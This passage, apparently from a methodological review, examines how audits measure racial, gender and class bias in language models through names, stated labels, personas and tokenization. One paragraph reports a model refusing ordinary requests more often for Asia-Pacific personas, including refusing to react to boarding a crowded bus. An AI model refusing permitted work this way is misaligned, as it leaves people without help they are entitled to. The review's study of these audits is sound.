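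They also scored that sentence for agency, or how strongly it presents the applicant as someone who takes initiative. They counted a difference as large if it exceeded 95 percent of the differences between seeds, so by definition 5 percent of seed changes were large. In Gemma, swapping an Asian man's name for a White woman's produced a large difference in 9.6 percent of cases. These were split almost evenly between the two directions (4.6 and 5.0 percent), and the average change was −0.001. In GPT-4o-mini, the rate of large differences was close to 5 percent for every pair of groups.

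A signed average misses changes like these because they cancel out. The changes may have little to do with race, though, because most occurred in sentences that were already unstable. In 72 to 88 percent of the sets where a name swap caused a large difference, changing the seed did too, compared with 18 to 21 percent of all sets.

Changing the seed is also a lenient baseline, because the models always picked the most probable next word and a new seed often gave an identical sentence. A new name changes the prompt, which can change the model's choice between two words of similar probability. Swapping two names of the same race and gender would be a fairer comparison, but the audit includes only swaps across races and swaps between a man's and a woman's name of the same race. The same-race swaps caused fewer large differences, and Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the demographic contrast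 drives the effect. But men and women of the same race shared a surname, such as Washington or Yang, so only the swaps across races changed the surname as well as the first name.

To see whether the differences matter, the researchers had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini score applicants from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini read only Gemma's evaluative sentences, scores within a set differed by two points or more in 14 percent of sets, compared with 5.4 percent when it read the résumés. This fell to 5.9 percent when it read the full summaries, so the factual sentences removed most of the extra variation. Direct scoring of the résumés slightly favored Black and Hispanic women, at about 5.7, over White men, at 5.5. This is in the same direction as Törnberg's result for Black names on hireability.

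### Comparing the two audits

| | Törnberg | Nghiem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge a stranger from two sentences | Summarize a résumé for a job |
| Models | 19 | 4 |
| Names | 200 first names in five groups | 320 first names, with surnames, in four racial groups |
| Source of the score | The tested model's own yes/no answer | A separate program that rates the summary |
| Scale | Share of "yes" answers, from 0 to 1 | Sentiment, from −1 to 1 |
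| Size of the name effect | 0.012 for "aggressive" with Black names, 0.076 for "hireable" with Arab names | Less than 0.01 |
| Where it appears | In the average answer | In occasional large changes to the evaluative sentence |

The numbers 0.012 and 0.01 are in different units. A difference of 0.012 is 12 extra "yes" answers per thousand, while 0.01 is half a percent of the sentiment scale and could arise without any individual judgment changing.

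The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast. Törnberg's models had to answer questions about character with hardly any evidence, so even a weak association could decide a close case, and would tend to decide it in the same direction each time. The résumé models had facts about several jobs to report and were told not to bring in sensitive attributes, so associations had little room to affect the output, except in the one sentence that asked for an opinion.

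## Audits that state the group instead of implying it

In both of these audits, a name was the only indication of race, and a model may not link a name with the intended group. A prompt that mentions "a Black man" removes this doubt by stating his race and gender, so the auditor doesn't have to choose representative names. But stating the group also adds words to the text, and a model may react to the wording rather than to race.

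In the advice experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, prompts that identified the user's group by a first name or by a description such as "a Black male" put it in an opening line of stored information about the user. When the description said the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 recognized this in more than 99 percent of prompts, and OLMo 2 in 65 percent. All three models recognized Black users far less often from names.

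The effects of Black names and of "Black" descriptions on the answers to individual prompts correlated at about 0.84, lower than the correlation of about 0.89 between the effects of "Black" and "White" descriptions. The answers therefore depended more on whether the prompt contained a name or a description than on which race the description stated. Part of the 0.84 correlation may also come from the format, since names and descriptions appeared in the same kind of line at the start of the prompt.

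Names rarely produced an average difference between Black and White users, while descriptions often did. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues (counting dialect and earlier conversations) produced significant differences in opposite directions, with one cue leading to higher salary figures or more "yes" answers for Black users and another doing so for White users.

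### Why text labeled "White" can look negative

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) examines sentiment classification using three sets of templates filled with words for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

| Template set | Example | Correct sentiment |
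|---|---|---|
| Amazon | It was a splendid show of [race] heritage. | Positive, neutral and negative in equal numbers |
| NS-Prompts | A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics. | Always neutral |
| Regard | [person of a stated race] was a pimp. | Mixed |

They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on about 12,000 sentences labeled for sentiment, then counted the models' errors on the templates. One error rate is the share of positive and neutral sentences that a model classifies as negative. The gap for group $g$ compares its error rate with the average over the six groups:

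$$d(g) = \text{FPR}(g) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h}\text{FPR}(h)$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-negative sentences that the model wrongly classifies as negative. Kohankhaki and colleagues calculated the same gap for sentences wrongly classified as positive.

On the Amazon templates, most models misclassified sentences labeled "White" as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them misclassified such sentences as positive less often. The Regard templates gave similar but smaller gaps. On the job descriptions, only RoBERTa and Llama 2 misclassified "White" sentences as negative significantly more often than average, but every model was less likely to classify them as positive. The pattern also appeared on the Amazon templates when six models classified sentences from a prompt, without training for the task.

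Most of the valence systems in the 2018 audit had shown the opposite pattern with names, rating sentences with European American names as more positive.

Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute their result to markedness, writers' tendency to mention a characteristic only when it departs from what readers would assume. Writers may specify "a female CEO" but leave out "male" when the CEO is a man. In English text from the web, White is usually the unstated default, so a phrase like "a White cartoonist" is rare. A model that has seen few such phrases may classify them erratically. On this view, the gap comes from the wording of the test and does not indicate a bias against White people.

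Two further experiments support the hypothesis. Sentences labeled "heterosexual", another unstated default, showed a similar pattern, and so did sentences about men, though less consistently. Proving the hypothesis would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that states everybody's race equally often, which Kohankhaki and colleagues left to future work because of the cost. They also suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO", which is much cheaper but less conclusive because "a CEO" can refer to people of any race.

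Markedness explains why the label is unusual, but not why unusual text would look negative rather than just confusing. Writers also often mention African Americans as a group, so markedness doesn't explain why sentences with that label had similar gaps in many of the models.

Some templates suggest a simpler explanation. Many readers would associate "a splendid show of White heritage" with white nationalism, but would make no such association for "a splendid show of Asian heritage", so a negative label for the first may be correct. The job descriptions don't have this double meaning, and with them the excess of negative errors disappeared in most models. The shortage of positive errors remained, however, so this explanation is also incomplete.

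Judging by the number of sentences per group, the result for White people also depends on only one term per template, while most other groups had two or three. An oddity of the word "White", which is also a color, would therefore affect that whole result.

The distortion may be shrinking. The difference in the rate of negative errors between the highest and lowest groups, averaged over the three template sets, was 0.207 for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 0.020 for Llama 3.

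Kohankhaki and colleagues did not test names. Names should largely avoid the problem, because writers name White people as readily as anyone else, and "Adam feels angry" is an ordinary sentence. But a rare name can pose the same problem as a rare phrase.

### Reactions to headlines in an assigned persona

Another way to state a group is to have the model play one of its members. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) instructed four models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano) to pretend to be, for example, a 25-year-old Black male. Three races (White, Black and Asian), two genders and two ages gave 12 personas. Each persona reacted to 300 false and 300 true headlines from fact-checking sites, once with the headline alone and once with a statement that it had been confirmed false or true.

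The models rated the reaction on six scales with three options each. One scale offered "calm", "neutral" and "angry", and the others covered mood, fear, confidence, control and mental state. Because the order of the options can influence a model's choice, AlDahoul and colleagues ran every prompt six times, once for each possible order. They kept a rating only if at least four of the six runs agreed.

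They coded the ratings as 0 for negative, 1 for neutral and 2 for positive, and fitted a regression for each model, scale and type of headline:

$$\log\frac{P(Y > k)}{P(Y \le k)} = -\theta_k + \beta_B\,\text{Black} + \beta_A\,\text{Asian} + \beta_F\,\text{female} + \beta_{60}\,\text{age 60}$$

$Y$ is the rating, $k$ is 0 or 1, and $\theta_k$ marks the boundary between adjacent ratings. Each of the four attributes equals 1 if the persona has it and 0 otherwise. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_B}$ compares a Black persona's odds of a higher rating with a White persona's. For example, if the White persona has a 50 percent chance of a positive rating, an odds ratio of 0.61 means the Black persona has a 38 percent chance.

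Of the 96 comparisons between Black and White personas, 92 were reliable enough to interpret and 84 were significant. In 82 of the 84, the Black persona received more negative ratings. The two exceptions were Claude's ratings for mood and control after it was told that a headline was false. For true headlines, the median odds ratio was 0.68 without the statement that the headline was true and 0.61 with it. The gap for anger was sometimes much larger. When the models were told that a headline was false, the odds ratio was 0.094 for Nemotron and 0.144 for GPT-5.4 mini, which would reduce a 50 percent chance of "calm" to 9 and 13 percent, respectively.

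Like the results from Törnberg's 19 models, the 84 comparisons are not independent, but the agreement among models from four companies is still striking. The ratings are also the opposite of what the markedness effect would predict. If the word "White" generally made text look negative to a model, the White personas should have received the more negative ratings. But every persona had a stated race. Without a plain "25-year-old male" for comparison, we can't tell whether "Black" made the ratings more negative or "White" made them more positive.

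Asking a model to play a person probably produces larger gaps between groups than asking it to judge a text about one. The text "Darnell feels angry" already gives the emotion, so the right answer is the same for any name. When a model reacts as a 25-year-old Black man to a headline about the death of Princess Diana, it has to invent the emotion, and the prompt describes him only by age, race and gender. A model that gave all 12 personas the same reactions could fairly be accused of ignoring the instruction, so the task encourages generalizations about groups.

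A difference of zero between groups isn't clearly the right answer either, since real groups may react differently to the same news. AlDahoul and colleagues caution that their ratings measure what models associate with a label, not how members of the group feel.

They did test one reasonable ground for a difference, that Black readers might be more troubled by news about racism or policing. Two of the researchers identified 42 of the 600 headlines as about race, immigration or policing. On the other 558, Black personas still received significantly more negative ratings in 80 of the 92 comparisons, with a median odds ratio of 0.59, compared with 0.61 on the 42. The difference therefore more likely comes from a general association between Black people and negative emotion than from a response to particular topics.

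### Nationality personas and real answers

One way to check a persona is to compare its answers with those of people from the group it represents. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which about 3,000 people in 16 countries described emotional events in their lives. They asked four small models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Mistral and GPT-4o mini) for the main emotion they would feel in response to each of 7,665 of these events. The models answered as people of 110 nationalities (22 from each of five world regions), with three versions of the instruction.

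For the event "a big fight with my parents", Gemma assigned anger to its American persona and sadness to its Zambian one. Across all events, the models assigned shame more often to personas from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy to African ones, and embarrassment to Western ones. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also had models explain some of their answers. For a heated discussion with a spouse, Llama assigned shame to its Chinese persona, citing Confucian values, and anxiety to its American one.

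The label could also stop a model from answering. Llama refused about 6 percent of requests with personas from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 3 to 4 percent for other regions. With a North Korean persona, it refused to give a reaction even to getting into a crowded bus.

For the comparison with people, the models had to choose among the seven emotions in the survey. Their accuracy, averaged over the four models, varied far more for some emotions than for others:

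| Emotion | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.85 (Australia) | 0.98 (Zambia) |
| Sadness | 0.75 (China) | 0.95 (Austria) |
| Anger | 0.33 (Sweden) | 0.66 (Malawi) |
| Shame | 0.20 (Australia, United States) | 0.65 (Malawi) |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that the models rely on national stereotypes. The comparison supports this only weakly, because every condition includes a nationality. Shame may be hard to recognize from a short description, whoever wrote it. The survey also contains almost the same number of events for each emotion, so it can't show whether people in one region feel shame more often than people in another.

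In a further test, each persona had a gender as well as a nationality. Male personas expressed more anger and shame, and female personas more sadness and fear. The accuracy figures from this test should be treated with caution, because the published accuracy for anger is exactly 0.05 higher for male personas than for personas without a gender in 15 of the 16 countries. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a regular difference, and the paper doesn't explain it.

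### Judging the person in a caption

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* also states gender in words, but has models judge another person's emotion. Each of its 1,000 image captions has a male, a female and a neutral version. The neutral version uses words such as "adult" and "this person" and provides an unmarked baseline, which the race experiments lacked. Six models chose the described person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

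For each model and emotion, a chi-square test compared how often the model chose that emotion for men and for women. Three of the six models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama) showed no significant differences. The rates differed significantly for doubt or confusion in GPT-4o mini, for pleasure in Mistral, and for anticipation and sensitivity in Llama, but not for anger in any model.

The paper counts three of six models as biased on at least one emotion, though it concludes that most are. Even three overstates the evidence, because only four of 155 tests were significant, and chance would produce about eight at the usual threshold. The test can also miss small, consistent differences because it treats the male and female captions as unrelated samples, although they are counterfactual pairs. It compares only totals, so opposite changes cancel. The experiment therefore rules out large average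 differences but not small ones.

Changing the prompt did not reduce the bias. Instructing Mistral to disregard any gender bias left the difference for pleasure borderline significant. Adding two example captions, one about a woman and one about a man with identical emotions, produced significant differences for five of the 26 emotions. Further training on 100 captions, each in a version about a woman and a version about a man, left no significant differences.

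The contrast with the nationality personas is consistent with a difference between playing a person and judging one. Models expressed more anger when they played men than when they played women, but showed no detectable difference in the anger they attributed to men and women in the same situation. However, the two experiments used mostly different models and texts, so the task may not be the only reason for the contrast.

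### Pain ratings with names and with labels

A fair comparison of names and stated identities has to use both cues with the same models, texts and question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) did this for pain ratings. Like an emotion label, a pain rating requires a judgment about what another person feels.

In their main test, Young and Matthews used 50 cases written by a clinician. In one condition, the case stated the patient's race and sex, describing, for instance, a 62-year-old Black woman. In the other, it gave only a first name and pronouns, with ten names for each combination of race and sex. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid. Young and Matthews tested 14 models, some with several reasoning settings, for a total of 17 configurations.

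| | Stated race and sex | First name |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations that rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Median difference in rating, Black minus White | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Largest difference in rating, Black minus White | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Differences from White men that were significant within a configuration | 6 | 0 |

All of these differences are tiny on a ten-point scale, and none remained significant after correction for all 1,386 comparisons in the study. In the six that were significant within a configuration, Black patients received a higher pain rating or more offers of an opioid.

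The evidence that labels had more effect than names is weak. Chance could easily explain the difference between 12 of 17 and 15 of 17. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without reasoning, rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's with labels and 0.140 points higher with names, but only the difference with labels was significant. Each case in the name condition compared a different pair of names, which probably added noise. Young and Matthews suggest that developers may have trained models to respond with care when a prompt states a protected attribute, which would explain a larger effect from labels.

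Stating the group can strengthen a stereotype. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly models associate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch influenced by several immigrant languages, with names typical of people with a migration background. The association was stronger when the prompt also stated the names' ethnic background and named the language varieties. If models have learned to avoid stereotypes when an identity is stated, they don't do so in every task.

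Young and Matthews describe the differences in their results as favoring Black patients, because a higher pain rating can lead to more treatment. But attributing more pain to Black patients is an error in the same direction as attributing more distress to Black personas. The two errors differ greatly in size, and one reason may be that the medical cases gave the models more evidence. The cases described symptoms and behavior, while the personas consisted of three attributes. In a pilot, Young and Matthews also included the patient's own pain rating. The models copied it in 61 to 100 percent of their answers, and identity had almost no effect because the text already contained an answer.

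In a smaller test with two full names per group, Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The difference averaged 0.133 points in comparisons with Baker but only 0.010 in comparisons with Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Baker had been the only White man in the test, the result would have looked like a racial difference, which is a risk specific to using names.

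### What agreement between the cues would show

A name effect can be smaller than the effect of a label even if race causes both. Suppose that a cue influences a model only through the race it infers, and that the model treats anyone it doesn't recognize as Black as if they were White. If it always recognizes the label, then:

$$\text{name effect} \approx q \times \text{label effect}$$

where $q$ is the share of Black-associated names from which the model infers that the person is Black. With the shares that Tonneau and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 (0.086 to 0.356), a gap of 0.15 between people labeled Black and White would shrink to between 0.01 and 0.05 with names. This is only a rough guide, because a name may influence a model through an association too weak for the model to report when asked about the person's race.

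If the label and the name both shift the output in the same direction, and the name effect is smaller by about this factor, race becomes a much more plausible cause. Otherwise, distortions from labels, such as unusual phrasing, and distortions from names, such as rarity, would have to produce the same result by coincidence. If neither has an effect, as was nearly the case for pain, the model probably doesn't use race much for that task.

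When racial labels change the emotion a model assigns but names don't, asking the model to infer race from the names helps to explain why. If it can't, the name test was too weak. If it can, the label's wording is the more likely cause. When names have an effect but labels don't, this suggests that the names convey something besides race, or that the model suppresses the effect only when race is stated.

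If a name and a stated group label have opposite effects, at least one of them is not measuring an attitude toward the group. The 2018 audit and the experiment with "White" sentences seem to conflict this way, but they used different models and templates. Testing "a cartoonist", "a White cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist" alongside names from both groups, in the same sentences, would show whether the conflict is real and which words cause it. None of the emotion experiments described here did this.

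## What a first name signals besides race

Replacing Lakisha with Katie in a sentence changes the person's implied race, but it also changes what the sentence suggests about their family background and age, and swaps a rare name for a common one. A higher anger score for Lakisha could come from any of these differences, even if the model associates the name with Black women.

Gender is the easiest signal to control, and the name lists in the 2018 audit balance it. Age is harder to control, since Nancy and Roger suggest an older person than Jasmine does. Names can also suggest region or religion. In the survey *Different names, different discrimination?*, 990 people in Flanders rated names for religiosity, social class and education as well as ethnic origin and gender. Some names bring a famous person to mind. *You are grounded!* found that older language models continued "Donald is a" very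 differently from the same phrase with other names, because they linked the name with Donald Trump.

### How well people recognize Black names

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity, if any, they associated with each of 20 names. The names came from New York State birth records, which list mothers' race and education. When the Black names appeared without a surname, 75 percent of answers identified them as Black. A surname common among Black Americans, such as Washington, raised this to 82.5 percent, and one common among White Americans, such as Meyer, lowered it to 66.5 percent.

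Recognition depended heavily on the education of the mothers who choose a name:

| Mothers' education | Black names recognized as Black | White names recognized as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of names | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter of names | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The figures for White names are low because some respondents saw them with Black or Hispanic surnames.)

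The pattern for Black names is not just a result of less educated mothers choosing more exclusively Black names. With the share of Black mothers held constant, the odds of recognition were still 2.8 times as high for the lowest quarter as for the middle half. The trend is reversed for White names. An auditor who picks the most recognizable names for both groups will therefore tend to compare Black names from less educated families with White names from more educated ones.

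Gaddis tested nine of the twenty African American names in the 2018 audit. More than 95 percent of respondents recognized Tanisha as Black when it came with a Black surname, but fewer than 65 percent recognized Jasmine. The lower rate for Jasmine fits the New York records, where only 33 percent of Jasmines had Black mothers, compared with 61 percent of Leroys and 84 percent of Latoyas. The 2018 audit gives all of these names equal weight.

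*Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is a larger resource for choosing names. In three surveys, 4,026 people judged the race, education, income and citizenship suggested by 600 full names. The most recognizable Black name was Lakisha Jackson, at 89.1 percent, and the most recognizable White name was Thomas Wagner, at 93.1 percent. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic rather than White. Most emotion templates use a first name alone, so the ratings for full names don't carry over exactly.

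### Class in the eyes of people and models

An earlier paper from the same research group, *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022), combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, people assumed that someone with a Black name had less education and income than someone with a White or Asian name, and that someone with a Hispanic name had even less. Even when told that a person had a state university degree, respondents placed that person in a lower class if the name was Black. The gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates, but still significant.

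Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, found little evidence that employers in their résumé experiment inferred social class from the names. Both results can be right, because the surveys asked people to think about class, while an employer reading a résumé has other things to consider, including the applicant's actual education and jobs. A sentence such as "Lakisha feels angry" is closer to the surveys in one respect, since it contains no other information about class.

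Models differ in which names they associate with class. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), models from four companies rated an audit's names for race, gender, socioeconomic status and familiarity. The models always identified the intended race, but one judged 93 percent of the Black-associated names to be lower status, while Qwen judged none of them to be. A panel of ten people gave lower-status ratings 56 percent of the time. The same list of names may therefore signal almost only race to one model and both race and class to another. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's answer to a direct question about status doesn't show what it uses to score emotion.

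A model can associate Black names with a lower class but do so in only a small share of its answers. In one test in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), where a name was the only clue to a person's race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned a lower-class status in 12 percent of its responses for Black people, 4 percent for White people and none for the other groups.

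### Rare names in older models

Names also differ in how they break into tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. This difference affects models but hardly affects people. Common words usually have their own token, while a tokenizer splits rarer ones into several. A model therefore learns about a common name as one unit but has to assemble a rare name from parts that also occur in other words.

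*Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) counts how often 3,757 American first names appear in text like that used to train four early models. In Wikipedia, the median White man's name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. BERT, the model inside Feder and colleagues' mood classifier, had a single token for 62 percent of White men's names but only 8 percent of Black women's. However, Black men's names were more common in Wikipedia than White women's, so not every minority group had rare names.

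Wolfe and Caliskan then measured whether BERT's representation of each name was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. Among the names of racial minorities, rarer names were closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. This suggests that rarity could affect sentiment without any association with race, but the result depended on the word list and the model. BERT's correlation fell to −0.02 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and the other three models' correlations were between −0.14 and 0.02 with the original list.

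Rare names also had more similar representations across contexts, which Wolfe and Caliskan took as a sign that the models had overfitted to the few contexts in which those names appeared in training. Their evidence also included a measurement of how much a name's representation changed between layers. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a coding error in that measurement, and its relationship with name frequency disappeared after the correction.

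An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy* (both names are on the 2018 lists), tried to separate the effect of race from that of the number of tokens in a name. They sorted 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens, and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. When the question was about Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". Repeating this for hundreds of words gives a profile of the mistakes each name tends to cause.

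An and Rudinger then tested whether the profiles of two groups of names could be told apart, by assigning each profile to the group whose average was closer. An accuracy of about 0.5 would mean the groups were indistinguishable, and 1 would mean they separated completely. BERT's profiles for Black and White women's names separated perfectly even when all the names were single tokens, so a difference in token count could not explain that result. Names of the same race and gender but different token counts also separated, so token count, or something closely related to it, mattered too. The differences were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other early models.

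This method detects a difference in pattern but doesn't measure its size or direction. Two groups can have perfectly distinct profiles even if neither makes the model noticeably more likely to choose a violent answer. The comparison also controls only partly for how common a name is, since names with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in frequency.

Rare names may mainly add noise. The trained models that Jeoung and colleagues tested were less consistent across rare names, but not significantly less accurate. If emotion scores behave similarly, rare names would increase the unsigned name effect without shifting the signed effect in a particular direction.

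### Matched names in current models

Tokenizers are more likely to represent White-associated first names as a single token than Black-associated ones. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) ran nearly half a million first names from Florida voter registrations through 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 of the more common names with clear demographic associations, 47.2 percent of White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of Black-associated names. Frequency and length explained part of the gap, but after adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for White-associated ones.

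Nayeem and Rafiei also asked whether tokenization makes a difference inside a model when race doesn't vary. They made 200 pairs of names. Both names in a pair belonged to the same racial and gender group and were similar in frequency, length and strength of association with that group, but one was a single token and the other was two or three.

They put the names into prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and loans. At an intermediate layer of the model, they read off the probability of various adjectives and computed a score for each name $s$:

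$$S(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, w_a$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability of adjective $a$, and $w_a$ is a weight between −5 and 5 for how strongly the adjective expresses the concept. For medical concern, the task closest to emotion attribution, "worried" has a weight of +4.06 and "healthy" has one of −2.88.

On the 100 pairs set aside for evaluation, single-token names scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.059 for medical concern and 0.131 for fellowship promise. Most of the difference came from Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, where the gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366. In Llama 3.1 the gaps were at most 0.026, and in Ministral 3 the gap for loans was negative.

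The internal gaps don't translate directly into different answers. At the output end of the models, the gap for medical concern reversed, with the split names scoring higher. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenization is the cause, because nobody outside the companies knows how often each name appeared in the training data. Even so, names that match on race, gender and frequency in the population can differ in ways that affect a model, and a gap between Black and White names may partly reflect those differences.

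### Which name a model chooses

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, October 2026) compared several signals in one experiment. Small open models filled the blank in sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025" by choosing between two names, drawn from the 500 most popular in the United States for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. The two names differed in decade in half of the trials and in gender in the other half. The results cover five models and 300,000 answers, although the paper mentions six models and its tables are inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma were tested.

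Bhetwal and colleagues fitted a regression to predict whether a model would choose the second name. Converting the published coefficients to odds gives the following ranges:

| Characteristic | Effect on the odds, across five models |
|---|---|
| Being listed first | Multiplied by 2.5 to 22 |
| Male name | Multiplied by 0.45 to 0.78 |
| Older name (1980s) | Multiplied by 0.93 to 1.90 |
| More popular name | Multiplied by 1.03 to 1.79 |
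| Whiter name | Multiplied by 0.94 to 1.21 |

The order of the options therefore mattered most, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. In two of the five models, the small effect of race disadvantaged White names. An audit that asks a model which of two people is angrier could easily attribute the model's preference for the first option to the names, unless it presents every pair in both orders.

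The low rank of race is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment varied age and gender by design but varied race only through whichever popular names came up. Popular names are often common in several groups. Gaddis found that White mothers in New York also chose most of the names that Black mothers used most. Distinctive names such as Lakisha might have had a larger effect. The ranking also depends on the units of each variable, since a one-unit difference in popularity isn't obviously comparable to a difference in gender.

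Some of the age effect isn't a bias either, since a name from the 1980s is a sensible choice for someone who "just celebrated a 45th birthday". Choosing a name is also a different task from assigning an emotion, so a model could prefer popular names in every blank and still give Katie and Lakisha the same anger score. Still, the study shows that models can react to a name's age and popularity, so an emotion audit should not assume that these have no effect.

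Bhetwal and colleagues also found little difference in token count between names that models chose often and names they chose rarely. They therefore left token count out of the regression, so their study is only a rough check on Nayeem and Rafiei's findings.

### One treatment with many versions

In causal terms, "a Black name" is one treatment with many versions, and Tanisha, Jasmine and Leroy are three of them. For a given sentence, the name effect is the difference between two weighted averages:

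$$\text{name effect} = \sum_i p_i\, Y(b_i) - \sum_j q_j\, Y(w_j)$$

$Y(b_i)$ is the model's output with the Black-associated name $b_i$, and $Y(w_j)$ is its output with the White-associated name $w_j$. The weights $p_i$ add up to 1, as do the weights $q_j$. In the 2018 audit, every weight was 1/20. Weighting the names by how many people have them would estimate a different average, in which Jasmine would count for more than Shaniqua if more people are called Jasmine.

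Whatever the names signal, the formula correctly gives the effect of replacing one list with the other. Choosing different names or weights changes the quantity being measured, which is separate from the statistical error of using only a few names. The difficulty is in interpreting the result as the effect of race.

Suppose that a model gives these average anger scores (invented for illustration) to four groups of names:

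| | Names from less educated families | Names from more educated families |
|---|---|---|
| Black-associated | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| White-associated | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The racial gap is 0.01 at either level of education. But an auditor who uses the most recognizable names for both groups will compare the top left cell with the bottom right one and get a gap of 0.02, half of which comes from class.

A study can separate the effects of two signals by using names for every combination of them. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) does this for gender and class with Spanish names. It tests gender alone with names such as Carla and Rodrigo, which signal no particular class. It tests the combination with Nayareth and Agustina as a lower-class and a higher-class woman's name, and Byron and Agustín as the men's equivalents. Each combination has only one first name, however, so anything peculiar to Byron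 would look like an effect of class.

Separating the effects of race and class is harder because names signal race less clearly as class rises. Gaddis paired DaQuan and Jabari because about 92 percent of the boys with either name had Black mothers, while the share of mothers with some college education was 12.8 percent for DaQuan and 56.8 percent for Jabari. But people are less likely to recognize a Black name as Black if it is more common in educated families. If a model gave Jabari a lower anger score than DaQuan, the reason could be Jabari's association with a higher class or its weaker association with Black people. An auditor would have to ask the model what race and class it infers from each name, and choose names that match in its answers as well as in birth records.

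### Matching names changes the question

Whether to match names on class depends on what the auditor wants to know. Crabtree and colleagues (2022) describe two positions. One treats the class signal as a "bug" that makes names a poor stand-in for race, so researchers should find Black and White names that suggest the same class. The other treats it as a "feature" because assumptions about class are part of how racial discrimination works, and removing them would remove some of the discrimination the study is meant to measure.

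A statistical argument supports the second position. If a model infers that Lakisha is Black, and from this that she is poor, the class inference is a consequence of the racial signal. Controlling for a consequence of a treatment removes part of the treatment's effect and can introduce new bias. Matching measures the effect that remains when the names suggest equal class, which is a legitimate quantity but not the full effect of signaling race. Which of the two should be called the "effect of race" is partly a philosophical dispute.

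The same choice arises with frequency and tokens:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Typical Black names with typical White names | How differently does the model score people who have these names? |
| Black and White names that suggest the same class | Does a racial signal matter when perceived class is equal? |
| Black and White names of equal frequency and token count | Does a gap remain when the model processes the names in a similar way? |
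| Black names that suggest different classes | How much does class matter among people perceived as Black? |

An auditor checking whether a complaint system sends Lakisha's messages to the wrong queue needs the first comparison, because the error harms Lakisha equally whether the model reacts to her race, her presumed income or the number of tokens in her name. A developer trying to fix the system needs the other comparisons, because a fault in how the model processes rare names needs a different fix from a stereotype about Black people or about poor people.

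Matching names on frequency is difficult because voter and birth records show how many people have a name, not how often it appears in training data. A famous person can make a rare name common online. The number of tokens in a name also differs between models, so a list matched for one model may not match for another. Of the names that Nayeem and Rafiei tested, 23,095 were a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, but only 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

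Matching can also leave an auditor with names that few people have. Only 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that was more common among children of Black mothers than children of White mothers. Matching those names to White names by the class they suggest and by how common they are narrows the group further, which makes the comparison cleaner but means the result applies directly to fewer people.

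## Whether the average holds for other names and sentences

Every audit tests only some of the possible names and sentences. The t-test in the 2018 audit accounted only for the choice of sentences, so a significant result supports a claim about the forty names tested. It does not show that the system would react the same way to other African American and European American names, although most readers would assume it does.

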